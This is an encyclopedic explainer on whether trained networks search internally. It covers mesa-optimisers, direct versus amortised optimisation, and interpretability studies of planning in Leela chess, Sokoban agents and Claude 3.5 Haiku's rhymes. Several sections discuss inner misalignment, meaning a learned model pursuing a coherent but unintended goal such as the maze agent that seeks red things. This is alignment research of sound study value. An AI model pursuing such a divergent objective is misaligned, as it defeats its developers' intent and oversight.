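# Partial and local optimisation in trained AI models

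## What it means for a trained model to optimise

Modern AI models are trained by optimisation, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its outputs score better on a measure the developers chose. The finished network may or may not optimise anything itself. It may generate several possible answers and pick the best, as a chess player does with candidate moves, or it may respond out of learned habit, as a fluent reader does to a familiar word. Partial and local optimisation is the idea that capable systems do some of each. They search for the best output only part of the time (partial), and when they search, they pursue the goal of the current task rather than one goal that governs everything they do (local). The idea comes from AI safety research, where much of the worry about learned systems is about a model that pursues a single wrong goal with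 great competence.

### How training works

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a network that classifies pet photographs. It must turn a colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels, which is 30,000 numbers, into a single number, 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. The loss is a formula that measures how far the network's answers are from the right ones over a set of examples, and good parameters are those that make the loss small.

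Gradient descent looks for such parameters step by step. Hanada compares it to finding the lowest point of a landscape in total darkness using only a ball, by repeatedly letting it roll a little and stopping it. Each step replaces a parameter θ with θ − ε·∂J/∂θ, where J is the loss, ∂J/∂θ is its slope at the current parameter values, and ε is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. For example, a toy network might have one parameter, θ, and the loss (θ − 3)². If training starts at θ = 0 with ε = 0.1, the slope is −6, so the first step moves θ to 0.6 and the loss falls from 9 to 5.76. Further steps bring θ ever closer to 3. In real networks, gradient descent updates billions of parameters at once in the same way.

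Gradient descent guarantees only that the loss goes down if the slope isn't zero and the step is small enough. Each step depends only on the slope at the current parameters, and training favours parameters that give good answers on the training examples, however the network arrives at them. Optimisation pressure is the influence that training has in this way on the parameters, and through them on behaviour.

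Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data or tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, gives the example of fine-tuning a general model on radiological images.

Reinforcement learning trains a model with scores, called rewards, instead of correct answers. The model produces a response and receives a reward, and training then makes highly rewarded responses more probable. The model is called a policy, meaning a rule that gives the probability π(y|x) of each response y in each situation x. In the simplest version, which Hanada derives, the update is the same one that would make y more probable in ordinary training, multiplied by the reward y earned.

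Then people use the model, a stage known as inference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates this stage with someone planning a trip. The model draws on what it has learned about geography, transport and food to produce an itinerary. The finished itinerary is not enough to tell whether the model compared it with others along the way.

### The training process and the trained model

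Training is clearly an optimiser, but a trained model may not be. Most of the vocabulary for this question comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). The paper defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, policies, strategies) for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented within the system. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches through possible parameters and scores them by the loss.

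"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the training process the base optimiser, and its criterion, such as the loss or the expected reward, the base objective. A trained network that is itself an optimiser is a mesa-optimiser (the paper gives "mesa" as Greek for "below", the opposite of "meta"). Its mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among its own candidate outputs. Programmers specify the base objective, but the mesa-objective is whatever objective training found that did well on the training data.

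Whether a system optimises depends on how it works internally, not on its results. A designer optimised a bottle cap to hold water in a bottle, and it does so very dependably, but it runs no search. According to Hubinger and colleagues, image classifiers are similar, in that training has optimised them for low error but they generally do not optimise anything themselves. A model that merely stores the correct output for every input, as a table would, can never be a mesa-optimiser, however well it scores. The term "mesa-optimiser" refers to the network itself, in so far as it runs a search, and not to a small agent that has arisen inside it.

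The usual alternative to search is a learned heuristic, a rule that maps a situation to a response without comparing alternatives. Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, for example. A riddle in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference between search and a heuristic. The riddle describes something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without reasoning steps immediately answered "sugar cube" and then interpreted the clues to fit. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, proposed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared them with the clues and chose coffee beans. This counts as search because the model compared several candidates against a standard and chose one, and anybody can read those steps in its text. If the first model had immediately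 answered "coffee beans", it would have been just as correct, and nobody could have told from the answer alone whether it had searched.

The definition is hard to apply. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in 2019 that it would be hard to establish whether any given model was a mesa-optimiser, because researchers could see little of what goes on inside a network and had no general and precise definition of "optimiser".

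### The claims that learned optimisation is partial and local

Under the 2019 definition, a trained model either is an optimiser or is not, and readers objected to this division early on. Hubinger and colleagues also published the paper online in instalments, and a commenter on one of them, *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, considered a policy that uses the same machinery sometimes to predict what other agents will do and sometimes to make its own plans. The commenter wrote that such a policy "contains an optimizer rather than being an optimizer". A co-author replied that the model would have learned all of this machinery and could use it for either purpose. The commenter agreed but still thought the difference significant, because the original definition seemed to require the whole policy to be the optimiser.

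According to another comment on the same page, a system with broad abilities might not divide cleanly into an objective and a set of capabilities that serve it. In that case, there would be no single obvious mesa-objective for it to carry into unfamiliar situations. The example was a person who wants a family at first and later decides on a life of public service because it is more fulfilling.

In *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World*, a short 2023 note on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI alignment research), DragonGod claims that learned optimisation is partial and local. It is partial because finding every output by search would take too much computation in an environment as rich as the real world. Systems that operate there, including people, therefore search at some moments and use learned heuristics at others, perhaps most of the time. It is local in that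 a plan serves a particular task, such as getting from London to Edinburgh. DragonGod reports having no global objective, meaning a single goal that all such plans serve over a lifetime, and believes the same is true of practically any intelligent system that could exist in the real world.

The first claim has a decent argument behind it, but the argument shows less than it may seem to. If search cannot produce all of a system's behaviour, heuristics must produce some of it, but how much they produce in a particular model is left open. A system might well run a rough search that takes little compute, and run it very often. The second claim relies on introspection and the example of a single trip. Some people do seem to organise much of their lives around one end, and it is not obvious that a trained network resembles a person in this respect. There are also arguments for and against a single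 goal that do not depend on the comparison with people.

The two claims are also independent. A system might rarely search but pursue the same goal each time it does, or it might search at every step but pursue a new goal in each task. Evidence that a model relies mostly on heuristics therefore doesn't show whether its plans serve a common goal.

Hubinger and colleagues had noticed that their argument depends on something close to the second point. In a footnote, they describe their ultimate worry as optimisation towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and say they assume that search brings enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They thought this assumption reasonable, but also thought it unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherence. DragonGod's claim of locality amounts to saying that search is not sufficient, since a system can search competently many times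 without those searches together pursuing a coherent objective.

In the fuller version of the note, DragonGod adds that planning may sometimes decide which heuristic to run, so search can control heuristics as well as work alongside them. DragonGod also treats partial optimisation as equivalent to what the writer Beren calls hybrid optimisation, a mixture of direct optimisation (solving each new problem by search) and amortised optimisation (applying a function learned from many solved problems). DragonGod raises the possibility that a model that searches for different things in different tasks might contain several mesa-optimisers rather than be one itself, but hesitates over this because it suggests many inner agents competing for influence. DragonGod claims only that one learned algorithm applies search to different objectives.

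The discussion accompanying *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* raises a more basic worry. Any mapping from inputs to outputs can be redescribed as a search for the minimum of some internal energy function, without changing the outputs. If such a redescription is enough, every system optimises and the term distinguishes nothing. Requiring an explicitly represented objective is one way to make the term informative. The discussion proposes another, which is to ask whether the system's behaviour is better predicted by assuming that it deliberately seeks extremes of an inner objective, using novel means if necessary, or by simply extrapolating from its past behaviour. The two tests could give different results for the same model, because the first concerns its internal structure and the second its behaviour.

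### When, on what, and towards what

Hubinger and colleagues imagine a developer who trains an agent by reinforcement learning to find its way through mazes. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and all the doors in the training mazes happen to be red. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things would therefore earn the same reward throughout training. They would behave differently only in a new maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door.

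This agent might optimise by planning a path through each maze. It might instead follow a habit, such as turning left at the end of a corridor, or plan only where its habits fail. Training directly optimised only its behaviour in mazes with red doors, since no reward ever depended on a blue door. When the agent does plan, its goal could be to reach doors or red things, and it might pursue that goal only inside mazes. Evidence that the agent plans would not show what it plans for, and neither would the full record of its rewards.

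### Two meanings of "local"

The word "local" has two unrelated uses in this subject. A local minimum is a setting of the model's parameters that no small change improves, though some distant setting may be better. Training can stop at such a setting, just as Hanada's ball comes to rest at the bottom of whichever valley it rolled into, which may not be the deepest one. The deepest point is the global minimum. A local objective is a goal that a trained model pursues only within a given task or context.

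Perfect training need not leave a model with one overall goal. Suppose a model is asked either for the shortest route between two towns or for the cheapest way to fill a shopping list. On a route request, the loss is the number of miles beyond the shortest route. On a shopping request, it is the number of pounds the chosen basket costs beyond the cheapest one. Suppose also that the trained model contains two search routines, one for each kind of request, and a learned rule that reads the request and starts the right one. If the model answers every training example perfectly, its loss is zero. Since the loss can't be negative, the model's parameters are at the global minimum.

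Yet both of the model's objectives are local. When asked for a route, it compares only miles, so it will send the traveller over an expensive toll bridge to save half a mile, even though it minimises cost on a shopping request. It never weighs miles against pounds. More training on the same examples would not change this, because the model is already at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is zero and gradient descent makes no further changes. Internally, the model has a rule that starts one search or the other, and no objective that covers both. "Do whatever the request asks" could be called a global objective, but only as a description of the model from outside.

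Another model might reach zero loss on the same examples by pursuing a single goal throughout, such as the user's approval. Conversely, a model stuck in a poor local minimum might also pursue a single goal in every context, but do it poorly.

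## Search as one part of how a model reaches its output

A model that searches only some of the time needs another way to reach an answer when it isn't searching. Beren Millidge (2022), in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, drew the distinction behind the term "hybrid optimisation". Direct optimisation computes the best response to a new situation when it arises, by comparing possible responses. In amortised optimisation, training fits a function to many problems and their solutions, and the model then answers a new problem just by evaluating that function. It is called amortised because the computation used in training is spread across all the later answers.

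### The two formulas

Millidge takes the mathematics from statistics, where the task is to infer something unseen from data. Suppose a slightly unreliable thermometer gives a reading x, and the task is to estimate the true temperature. The answer is a bell curve over possible temperatures, and a number θ fixes where the curve peaks. (In gradient descent θ stood for a network's weights. Here it is the answer to one problem.) Direct optimisation solves

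θ⋆ = argmin over θ of KL[q(θ; x) ‖ p(x, θ)]

"Argmin over θ" gives θ⋆, the value of θ that makes the quantity after it smallest. The candidate bell curve is q(θ; x). The term p(x, θ) is the probability, under some model of how thermometers err, that this reading and a given true temperature occur together. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly one distribution matches another. The procedure shifts the curve until it fits this one reading as well as possible, then starts over for the next reading.

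One reader of the post found it odd to compare a curve over temperatures with the joint probability of readings and temperatures. Dividing p(x, θ) by the overall probability of the reading gives the probability of each temperature given that reading. This changes the divergence only by a constant that doesn't depend on θ, so the answer is the same either way.

Amortised optimisation solves a different problem:

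φ⋆ = argmin over φ of E[L(θ⋆, f(x; φ))]

Here, the dataset D contains solved cases, each pairing a reading x with its correct answer θ⋆. The function f, usually a neural network, has weights φ and gives the answer f(x; φ). The loss L measures how far that answer is from θ⋆, and E is the average over D. The minimisation is over φ and happens once, during training. After that, answering a new reading takes a single evaluation of f.

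*Tutorial on amortized optimization* (Amos, 2022) uses a more general form in which x is any situation, y any candidate answer and f(y; x) the score to minimise. For a walking robot, x might be the angles and speeds of its joints and y the forces to apply to them. Amos also shows that solved cases are optional, because training can score the network's own answers with the objective. Even when trained this way, what Amos calls a fully amortised model doesn't use the objective after training.

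In the discussion of Millidge's post, a reader describes two ways to optimise a language model's answers using a reward model, a network that scores them. A developer can have the language model write many answers and return the one with the highest score, which is direct optimisation. Or the developer can use the scores as rewards in reinforcement learning until a single answer usually scores well, which amortises the same search.

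### When learned answers pay for themselves

A planner for a board game might have 30 moves available in each position and look four moves ahead, so it examines 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play for every decision. Suppose that training a policy to play equally well takes as much compute as examining 10¹² lines. Ignoring the compute needed to run the policy, training it starts to save compute after 10¹² / 810,000, or about 1.2 million, decisions. If the planner looks only three moves ahead, it examines 27,000 lines per decision, and the threshold rises to about 37 million decisions. At five moves ahead, the threshold falls to about 41,000. Amortising search into a policy therefore saves compute soonest when the search is deep and the same kind of problem recurs often, provided that the policy can match the planner.

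A trained model can be much faster at run time than an optimiser. Amos reports that a learned policy for a simulated humanoid robot took 0.65 milliseconds to choose actions for 1,000 states, about a thousand times faster than optimising them from scratch. In a task with images of handwritten digits, a network solved 1,024 inference problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while an ordinary solver took 8 seconds to reach the same quality. Neither comparison includes training time.

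*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training and search trade off in Hex, a game where two players race to connect opposite sides of a board. Jones trained about 200 models with AlphaZero, a method in which a network learns a game by playing against itself with the help of a search. On a nine-by-nine board, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in the compute used for search during play at the same strength, until no search remained. This surprised Jones, who had expected search during play to need much less compute than training for the same improvement. Search has to improve only the current move, while training has to improve play across all the positions that might come up. Hex has simple rules and no hidden information, so the exchange rate may be quite different elsewhere.

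### How hybrids work

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, uses learned functions at two points in its search. A learned policy gives each legal move a probability, and the search starts from the moves that look promising. As the program explores possible continuations, a learned value function estimates who is winning at a position some way ahead, so the search can stop there without playing the game to its end. The program then compares the results and makes its move. If a policy like this narrowed the 30 moves of the earlier example to 3, looking four moves ahead would mean examining 81 lines instead of 810,000. However, the search may never examine a good move if the policy gives it a very low probability.

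In AlphaZero, search also improves the heuristic. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), its training includes the loss −πᵀ log p, where p lists the network's probabilities for the moves and π lists the search's. For example, in a position with two moves, the network might give the first a probability of 0.3 while the search gives it 0.8. The loss is then about 1.03. It falls to its minimum, about 0.50, when the network also gives the move 0.8. The network learns to propose immediately what the search took longer to find, and the next search starts from better proposals. Repeating this took AlphaZero from random to superhuman play without any human games.

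Some hybrids, such as the "semi-amortised" models Amos describes, learn a good starting guess and then improve it by gradient descent on the objective rather than by searching a tree of moves. *Iterative Amortized Inference*, a 2025 paper, sorts methods by whether they learn the starting point, the rule for improving it or the whole route from problem to answer. These are reasons to treat direct and amortised optimisation as the ends of a spectrum, as DragonGod (2023) does in *Beren's "Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation"*, a summary of Millidge's post.

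People seem to be hybrids too. Millidge cites work in cognitive science which holds that people rely almost entirely on habit when a task is familiar, when they aren't concentrating or when they are doing several things at once. They can plan when a task is new and difficult and they have enough energy. Someone driving to work hardly considers the route until a road is closed. People shift between habit and planning as the task demands, but AlphaGo can't, because its designers fixed where it uses its learned functions.

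### Does a capable system have to be a partial optimiser?

DragonGod's case for partial optimisation is that full search is intractable in a rich environment, while learned heuristics take little compute to run. A rich environment is continuous, partly hidden, affected by chance and full of possible actions. DragonGod thinks better algorithms won't make full search tractable there, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

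No computer could evaluate every strategy in Go, let alone every plan for acting in the world. AlphaGo still searches before every move, using heuristics to limit how much it examines each time.

A search can also take little computation if it runs over the right units. Somebody planning a trip compares trains with flights and never considers individual muscle movements. *Agency As a Natural Abstraction* argues that high-level models of this kind make vast environments manageable, and concludes that sufficiently difficult training objectives will naturally produce mesa-optimisers. In the discussion of DragonGod's summary, a commenter pointed out that people are rather good at direct optimisation when they want to be, and gave MuZero, a DeepMind program that plans with a learned model of its environment, as an artificial example. DragonGod replied that abstractions may turn a problem into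 a simpler one that suits search. That seems right, but a trained model has to learn those abstractions, so even a planner that plans constantly is still a hybrid of search and learned abstractions.

In a reply to readers, Millidge raised a further problem with long plans, which is that small prediction errors grow quickly. If an error of one centimetre doubles at every step, it exceeds ten metres after ten steps. In practice, engineers have their systems make a short plan, carry out the first part, check the result and plan again. The growing errors limit how far ahead a search is useful, but replanning means searching at every step, which fits poorly with DragonGod's picture of occasional search.

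Heuristics take little compute to run, but Amos notes that learning one often takes more compute than solving the original problems would have. Amortisation works best when the problems are similar and their solutions change smoothly from case to case. It works poorly when the range of problems is very wide or when answers have to be highly accurate. The richness of the real world therefore makes it hard to amortise as well as hard to search. For problems where answers are easy to check, Amos suggests using the learned answer when it passes the check and calling a slower solver when it doesn't. Such a system would be a partial optimiser in DragonGod's sense, since it would search only when the learned answer failed the check.

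It is less clear whether training would produce such an arrangement inside one network. A standard network does the same amount of computation on every input of a given size, so skipping a search on easy inputs saves no computation. However, the network has limited room in its layers. *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a training programme for alignment researchers, argues that a network with n layers that could fit in only n steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that filled the same layers with heuristics. This is a better argument for heuristics in current networks than the general one about rich environments, though it could equally favour a network that never searches.

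### What counts as search

The objection that every input-output rule minimises something can be stated exactly. For any rule f, define the energy E(x, y) = (y − f(x))², which has its lowest value, zero, at y = f(x). In this sense, a pocket calculator that doubles numbers minimises (y − 2x)². But writing this energy down requires already knowing the rule, and it adds no predictions. The calculator runs no search, so it does not meet the definition of an optimiser in *Risks from Learned Optimization*. *Learning Iterative Reasoning through Energy Minimization* describes a system that does. It learns an energy function over possible outputs and solves a problem by moving step by step towards an output with lower energy. This system uses the energy to compute its answer, and stopping the process early would give a different answer.

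For a system whose inner workings are unknown, the predictive test from the discussion of *Some Nuance on Learned Optimisation in the Real World* is more practical. A delivery robot, for example, might have always crossed the same bridge. When the bridge closes, an observer who extrapolates from the robot's record expects it to drive up to the barrier. An observer who assumes that it searches for a way to reach the customer expects a detour it has never taken. If the robot takes the detour, the assumption of search has given the better prediction. On ordinary days both observers predict the same thing, so the test works only in unfamiliar situations. Even then it is fallible, because a good enough heuristic about closed roads would also produce the detour.

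A language model at temperature 0 is an awkward case. It always outputs the most probable next word, so, as a commenter on DragonGod's summary observed, it also takes an argmax, comparing thousands of candidates by score. However, the network has already produced all the scores at once, and picking the largest is trivial. The interesting question is whether the network compared alternatives while computing the scores.

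Millidge doubted that a forward pass, in which an input goes once through the network's layers, could involve much search, because it has a fixed length and no loops or branches of the sort that tree search needs. Another commenter thought this too confident, because nobody knows what architecture direct optimisation requires. A loop with a fixed number of rounds can be written as a sequence of steps. For instance, three rounds of gradient descent on a candidate answer could occupy three successive stages of a network, each slightly improving the previous candidate, and someone looking for loops would miss them. The network's depth still limits the number of rounds, so short searches are plausible, but Millidge's doubt about long ones remains.

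The same disagreement arose over a specific prediction. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* predicts that networks trained on the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, will not rediscover the standard step-by-step algorithm. A commenter expected them to if they had more layers than the largest weight the algorithm must handle. Settling such questions requires experiments that look inside networks.

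The post's main example is a chess grandmaster with one second to move. The grandmaster probably isn't simulating many moves. Years of play, including much slow calculation, have left heuristics that give roughly the move a longer search would have found. The move then results from earlier search, even though the grandmaster did not search when choosing it. AlphaZero's training creates the same situation deliberately. The post also quotes an Elo rating (the scale used for chess players) of 3,055 for AlphaGo Zero's network playing without tree search. Strong play of this kind is poor evidence of search. A better test would be to change a rule of the game slightly, so that the old habits give bad moves, and see whether the player adapts at once. According to the post, there is probably no sharp boundary, and models mix heuristics and fragments of search in proportions that change gradually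 as they become more capable.

### Behaviour outside the training data

Millidge cares about the distinction mainly because he expects the two kinds of optimiser to behave differently in unfamiliar situations. With enough compute, a direct optimiser can depart from its past behaviour by any amount. For example, a chess program with only the rules and a deep enough search may find a sacrifice that nobody has played. An amortised optimiser depends on how its learned function generalises beyond its training examples, and Millidge expects its behaviour to stay close to what it did before. With unlimited compute, the direct optimiser finds the best solution, while the amortised one arrives at the best statistical description of the solutions in its data. He concludes that asking a language model for a textbook from the year 2100 can't work, even in theory, because the best prediction from present-day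 text is what people today would guess such a book contains.

On this view, amortised systems are probably safer. Developers can influence them through the dataset as well as the reward, sudden jumps in ability from little data are less likely, and the main danger is misgeneralisation, in which the learned function extends wrongly to new cases. But a system can stay close to its past behaviour and still not do what its developers wanted. The maze agent that learned to approach red things would behave much as before in a maze with a blue door, and go to the wrong place. More generally, DragonGod notes that an amortised policy can look like a direct optimiser on its training data and diverge arbitrarily far from one elsewhere.

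Another reader asked where the training data come from. If developers spend extra compute on an agent's exploration, any unwanted solution the agent finds can enter the dataset, and the amortised policy then learns it. Removing such solutions from the data might be as hard as excluding them from a search. AlphaZero's network, for example, learns from moves that a search found and that may not appear in any human game.

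Reasoning models arrived after Millidge's post and put some of its expectations in doubt. The limits of a single forward pass now matter less, because a language model feeds each word it writes into the next pass. It can therefore use its text to search across thousands of passes, proposing a candidate, checking it and trying another. Millidge described step-by-step prompting as drawing out a very basic planning ability, but thought that optimisers spanning several passes would probably be hard to form in ordinary text prediction. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to reward correct final answers, which encourages whatever written steps lead to them.

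This kind of training also weakens the argument about the textbook. A model rewarded for correct solutions is no longer trained only to match text that people have written, and a correct proof that no human has produced earns the full reward. Letting the same model write for longer can also improve its answers without further training, so tests that let it write only a little may underestimate what it can do when it writes more. That makes it harder to characterise a model's behaviour before release, which Millidge hoped would be possible for amortised systems.

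His guess that advanced AI would be a hybrid that relies mostly on amortised computation has held up better. A reasoning model uses a learned function to generate each candidate, and often to judge it too. Its written steps can also make it look as if it searches more than it does, because a model can list alternatives as a learned pattern when its answer was fixed before the comparison began.

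## What has been found when researchers looked for search inside networks

Researchers can seldom tell from a network's answers whether it compared alternatives, so several groups have examined its activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the network processes an input. A network that plans has to represent its possible later actions somewhere. Researchers have found such representations in a chess network, in networks that play a puzzle game and in a language model. In each case, changing the representation also changed the network's behaviour.

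### Reading a plan and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a particular fact from a network's activations. With a chess network, they can record the activations on thousands of positions, note the best move two turns later in each, and train the probe to predict that move. Most probes are linear. They multiply the activations g by learned weights w_k for each possible answer k, add up the results to get a score w_k·g, and choose the answer with the highest score. Such a simple classifier can hardly work out a chess move by itself. As a check, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw input, and see how much worse it does.

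An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network might not use it. For instance, the activations might reflect only where a knight can go now, and the probe could use this to guess where it will go later. To test this, researchers change the activations and let the network finish its computation. They may set some activations to zero (ablation), replace them with activations from a different input (activation patching) or push them in a chosen direction (steering). If the output changes as predicted, the network was using the information.

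Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, applied both tests to a network that plays a game about pushing boxes onto targets. For activations h and a probe with weights p, their edit was

h′ = h + p · max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

This is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to at least α. If h = (1, 2), p = (0, 1) and α = 5, the score starts at 2 and the edit gives h′ = (1, 5).

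One of their probes predicted the direction in which the agent would leave each square. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, was 72 out of 100. But when the researchers edited the activations to indicate another direction, the agent moved in that direction in only 7% of cases. A probe for the direction in which boxes would move had an F1 score of 86, and edits based on it worked in 49% of cases. Many of the failures were pushes that would have made the level unsolvable. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious deadlock, the success rate rose to 82.5%. Both probes predicted moves fairly well, but the agent relied much more on the information about boxes than on the information about its own direction.

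Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that a network is searching, because the network could compute future moves along a single line of play and use the result without ever comparing that line with another.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a chess engine that normally combines a network with a tree search, as AlphaZero does. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied Leela's network without the tree search. The network alone chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers and still reaches a rating above 2,600 on the chess site Lichess. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, so the researchers could look for a future move in the activations for the square where the piece would land.

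The researchers began with 900,000 puzzles that each have one winning move. They kept only those that Leela solved and a weaker version of the network could not, which left about 22,500. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4, which is the third move if each side's turn counts as one.

For each puzzle, the researchers made a slightly altered board, for example with one piece removed. They chose alterations that changed Leela's output a lot but hardly affected the weaker network's, because simple heuristics would probably miss the importance of such a change. Then they ran Leela on the original board while replacing the activations on one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board. In layer 10, replacing the activations on the square of the third move lowered the log odds of the correct first move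 by 1.88 on average. (The log odds of a probability p are ln(p/(1 − p)), so a move at 50% would fall to 13%.) Apart from the altered square and the square of the first move, the most sensitive other square on each board lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

The researchers also found part of the route by which this information reaches the first move. Attention heads carry information between positions in a transformer, which here are squares. One head in layer 12 often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. It has 64 × 64 = 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting the weight for these two squares in that direction to zero reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 together. A probe modelled on this head predicted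 the square of the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that Leela looks ahead, but it comes from puzzles that Jenner and colleagues selected because solving them seemed to require it. They don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and they didn't test whether it compares different lines of play.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the experiments to later moves. Patching the square of the fifth move affected Leela's choice in most types of five-move puzzle, but had almost no effect in some. The seventh move (the player's own fourth) seemed to be near the limit of Leela's look-ahead, since the probe identified it better than chance but with low accuracy. The head in layer 12 mattered more when checkmate was near, while another head was more active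 in positions without a checkmate.

To test whether Leela compares lines of play, Cruz used 609 puzzles in which it gave about equal probability to two good first moves. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other. So the later consequences of both lines affect the choice between them, much as they would in a small search. However, Cruz could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Two learned patterns might give the same result if each recommended a move and weakened when a relevant square changed.

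### When heuristics override look-ahead

Leela can also find a winning move partway through its computation and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read out the move that the network would choose if its computation stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, the correct move appeared at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. Using filters similar to those of the original study, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", alongside 23,601 that Leela solved.

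Look-ahead seemed to work normally in the forgotten puzzles. A probe could read the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's square still had an unusually large effect. But 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of them Leela replaced the solution with a quiet move. The late layers increasingly favoured safe play, such as protecting the king. When Sandmann and colleagues steered layer 13 to give less weight to the opponent's threats, Leela solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had forgotten.

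This suggests that a learned preference for safety overrides the result of look-ahead, although the steering experiment is less conclusive than it looks. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same steering also let Leela solve about a third of those that no layer had solved before. The steering may therefore have made Leela more aggressive in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of their solutions are sacrifices. With steering, Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

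The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela's developers trained the network to match the moves favoured by a tree search, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move. The positions had probably never come up in training, and the network applied a preference that works well in ordinary games. In DragonGod's account of partial optimisation, heuristics take over where search would require too much computation, but in Leela they sometimes override a better answer that the network has already computed.

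### Plans in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The networks that researchers have studied most on this game are recurrent, meaning they pass activations from each step to the next. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before every move. Its training was model-free, so it received rewards for its moves but no separate model of how the game responds to them.

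Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained two probes to make predictions about each square. One predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square, and the other predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Each probe had only 160 parameters and used the activations at a single square, yet both did far better than probes that received the raw board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows formed connected paths from boxes to targets. On some boards, the arrows first traced an obvious but blocked route and then changed to a longer one. Changing the agent's representations of these directions also steered it towards different plans.

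Taufeeque and colleagues found in 2024 that the network plans far ahead. Their probe could predict over 90% of box movements 50 steps before they happened. That is a much longer span than in chess, but many Sokoban steps just continue a walk or a push, so the 50 steps involve fewer decisions. Letting the network compute for six steps before moving at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. During such steps, its plan became longer and more accurate.

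The agent also learned to give itself this extra time, which lets it do more computation on a hard level before it commits itself. It sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduces its reward by 0.1. Most of these circles start within the first five steps of a level. At the start of a circle, the plan the probe reads is usually worse than at comparable moments elsewhere (an F1 score of 51 against 68), and it then improves faster than usual. When the researchers forced the agent to wait six steps first, about 75% of the early circles disappeared.

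Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the plan forms. The network's activations include many grids, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. In some channels, a high number on a square means the agent will push a box from there in a particular direction, so a series of high numbers marks a planned path. Learned weights extend these paths a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, and the same weights pass these back along a blocked path until the path fades and another can replace it.

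When two paths compete, each weakens the other until only the stronger one stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but one soon vanished. When the researchers removed the weights through which the paths suppress each other, both stayed active. Erasing what the 59 path-holding channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four more networks they trained from different random starts.

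The method has a limited range. With an output stage modified to accept larger boards, the 2024 network solved simple zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, no matter how much computing time it was given. In 2025, the researchers multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, and the network could then maintain a path long enough to solve a 40-by-40 level. The original failure therefore happened at least partly because the network's representation of a path weakened with distance.

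### Planning a rhyme

A language model writes one word at a time, but the earlier words in a rhyming line have to lead to the rhyme. Researchers looked for signs that Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes in advance. They used a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's activations as features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. In one poem, features for "rabbit" were active at the end of the first line, before the model began the second. These features also influenced words leading up to the rhyme in the second line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead.

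In 25 other poems, the researchers activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the same point, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light". The model normally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" active it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". It changed the whole line to reach "green", even though "green" doesn't rhyme with "light".

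The plan covers one line and aims for a word that rhymes and makes sense. The model may represent more than one candidate, since "habit" was available as a substitute, but the experiments don't show that it scores the candidates against each other. The first line might just activate several associated words, with the strongest guiding the next line.

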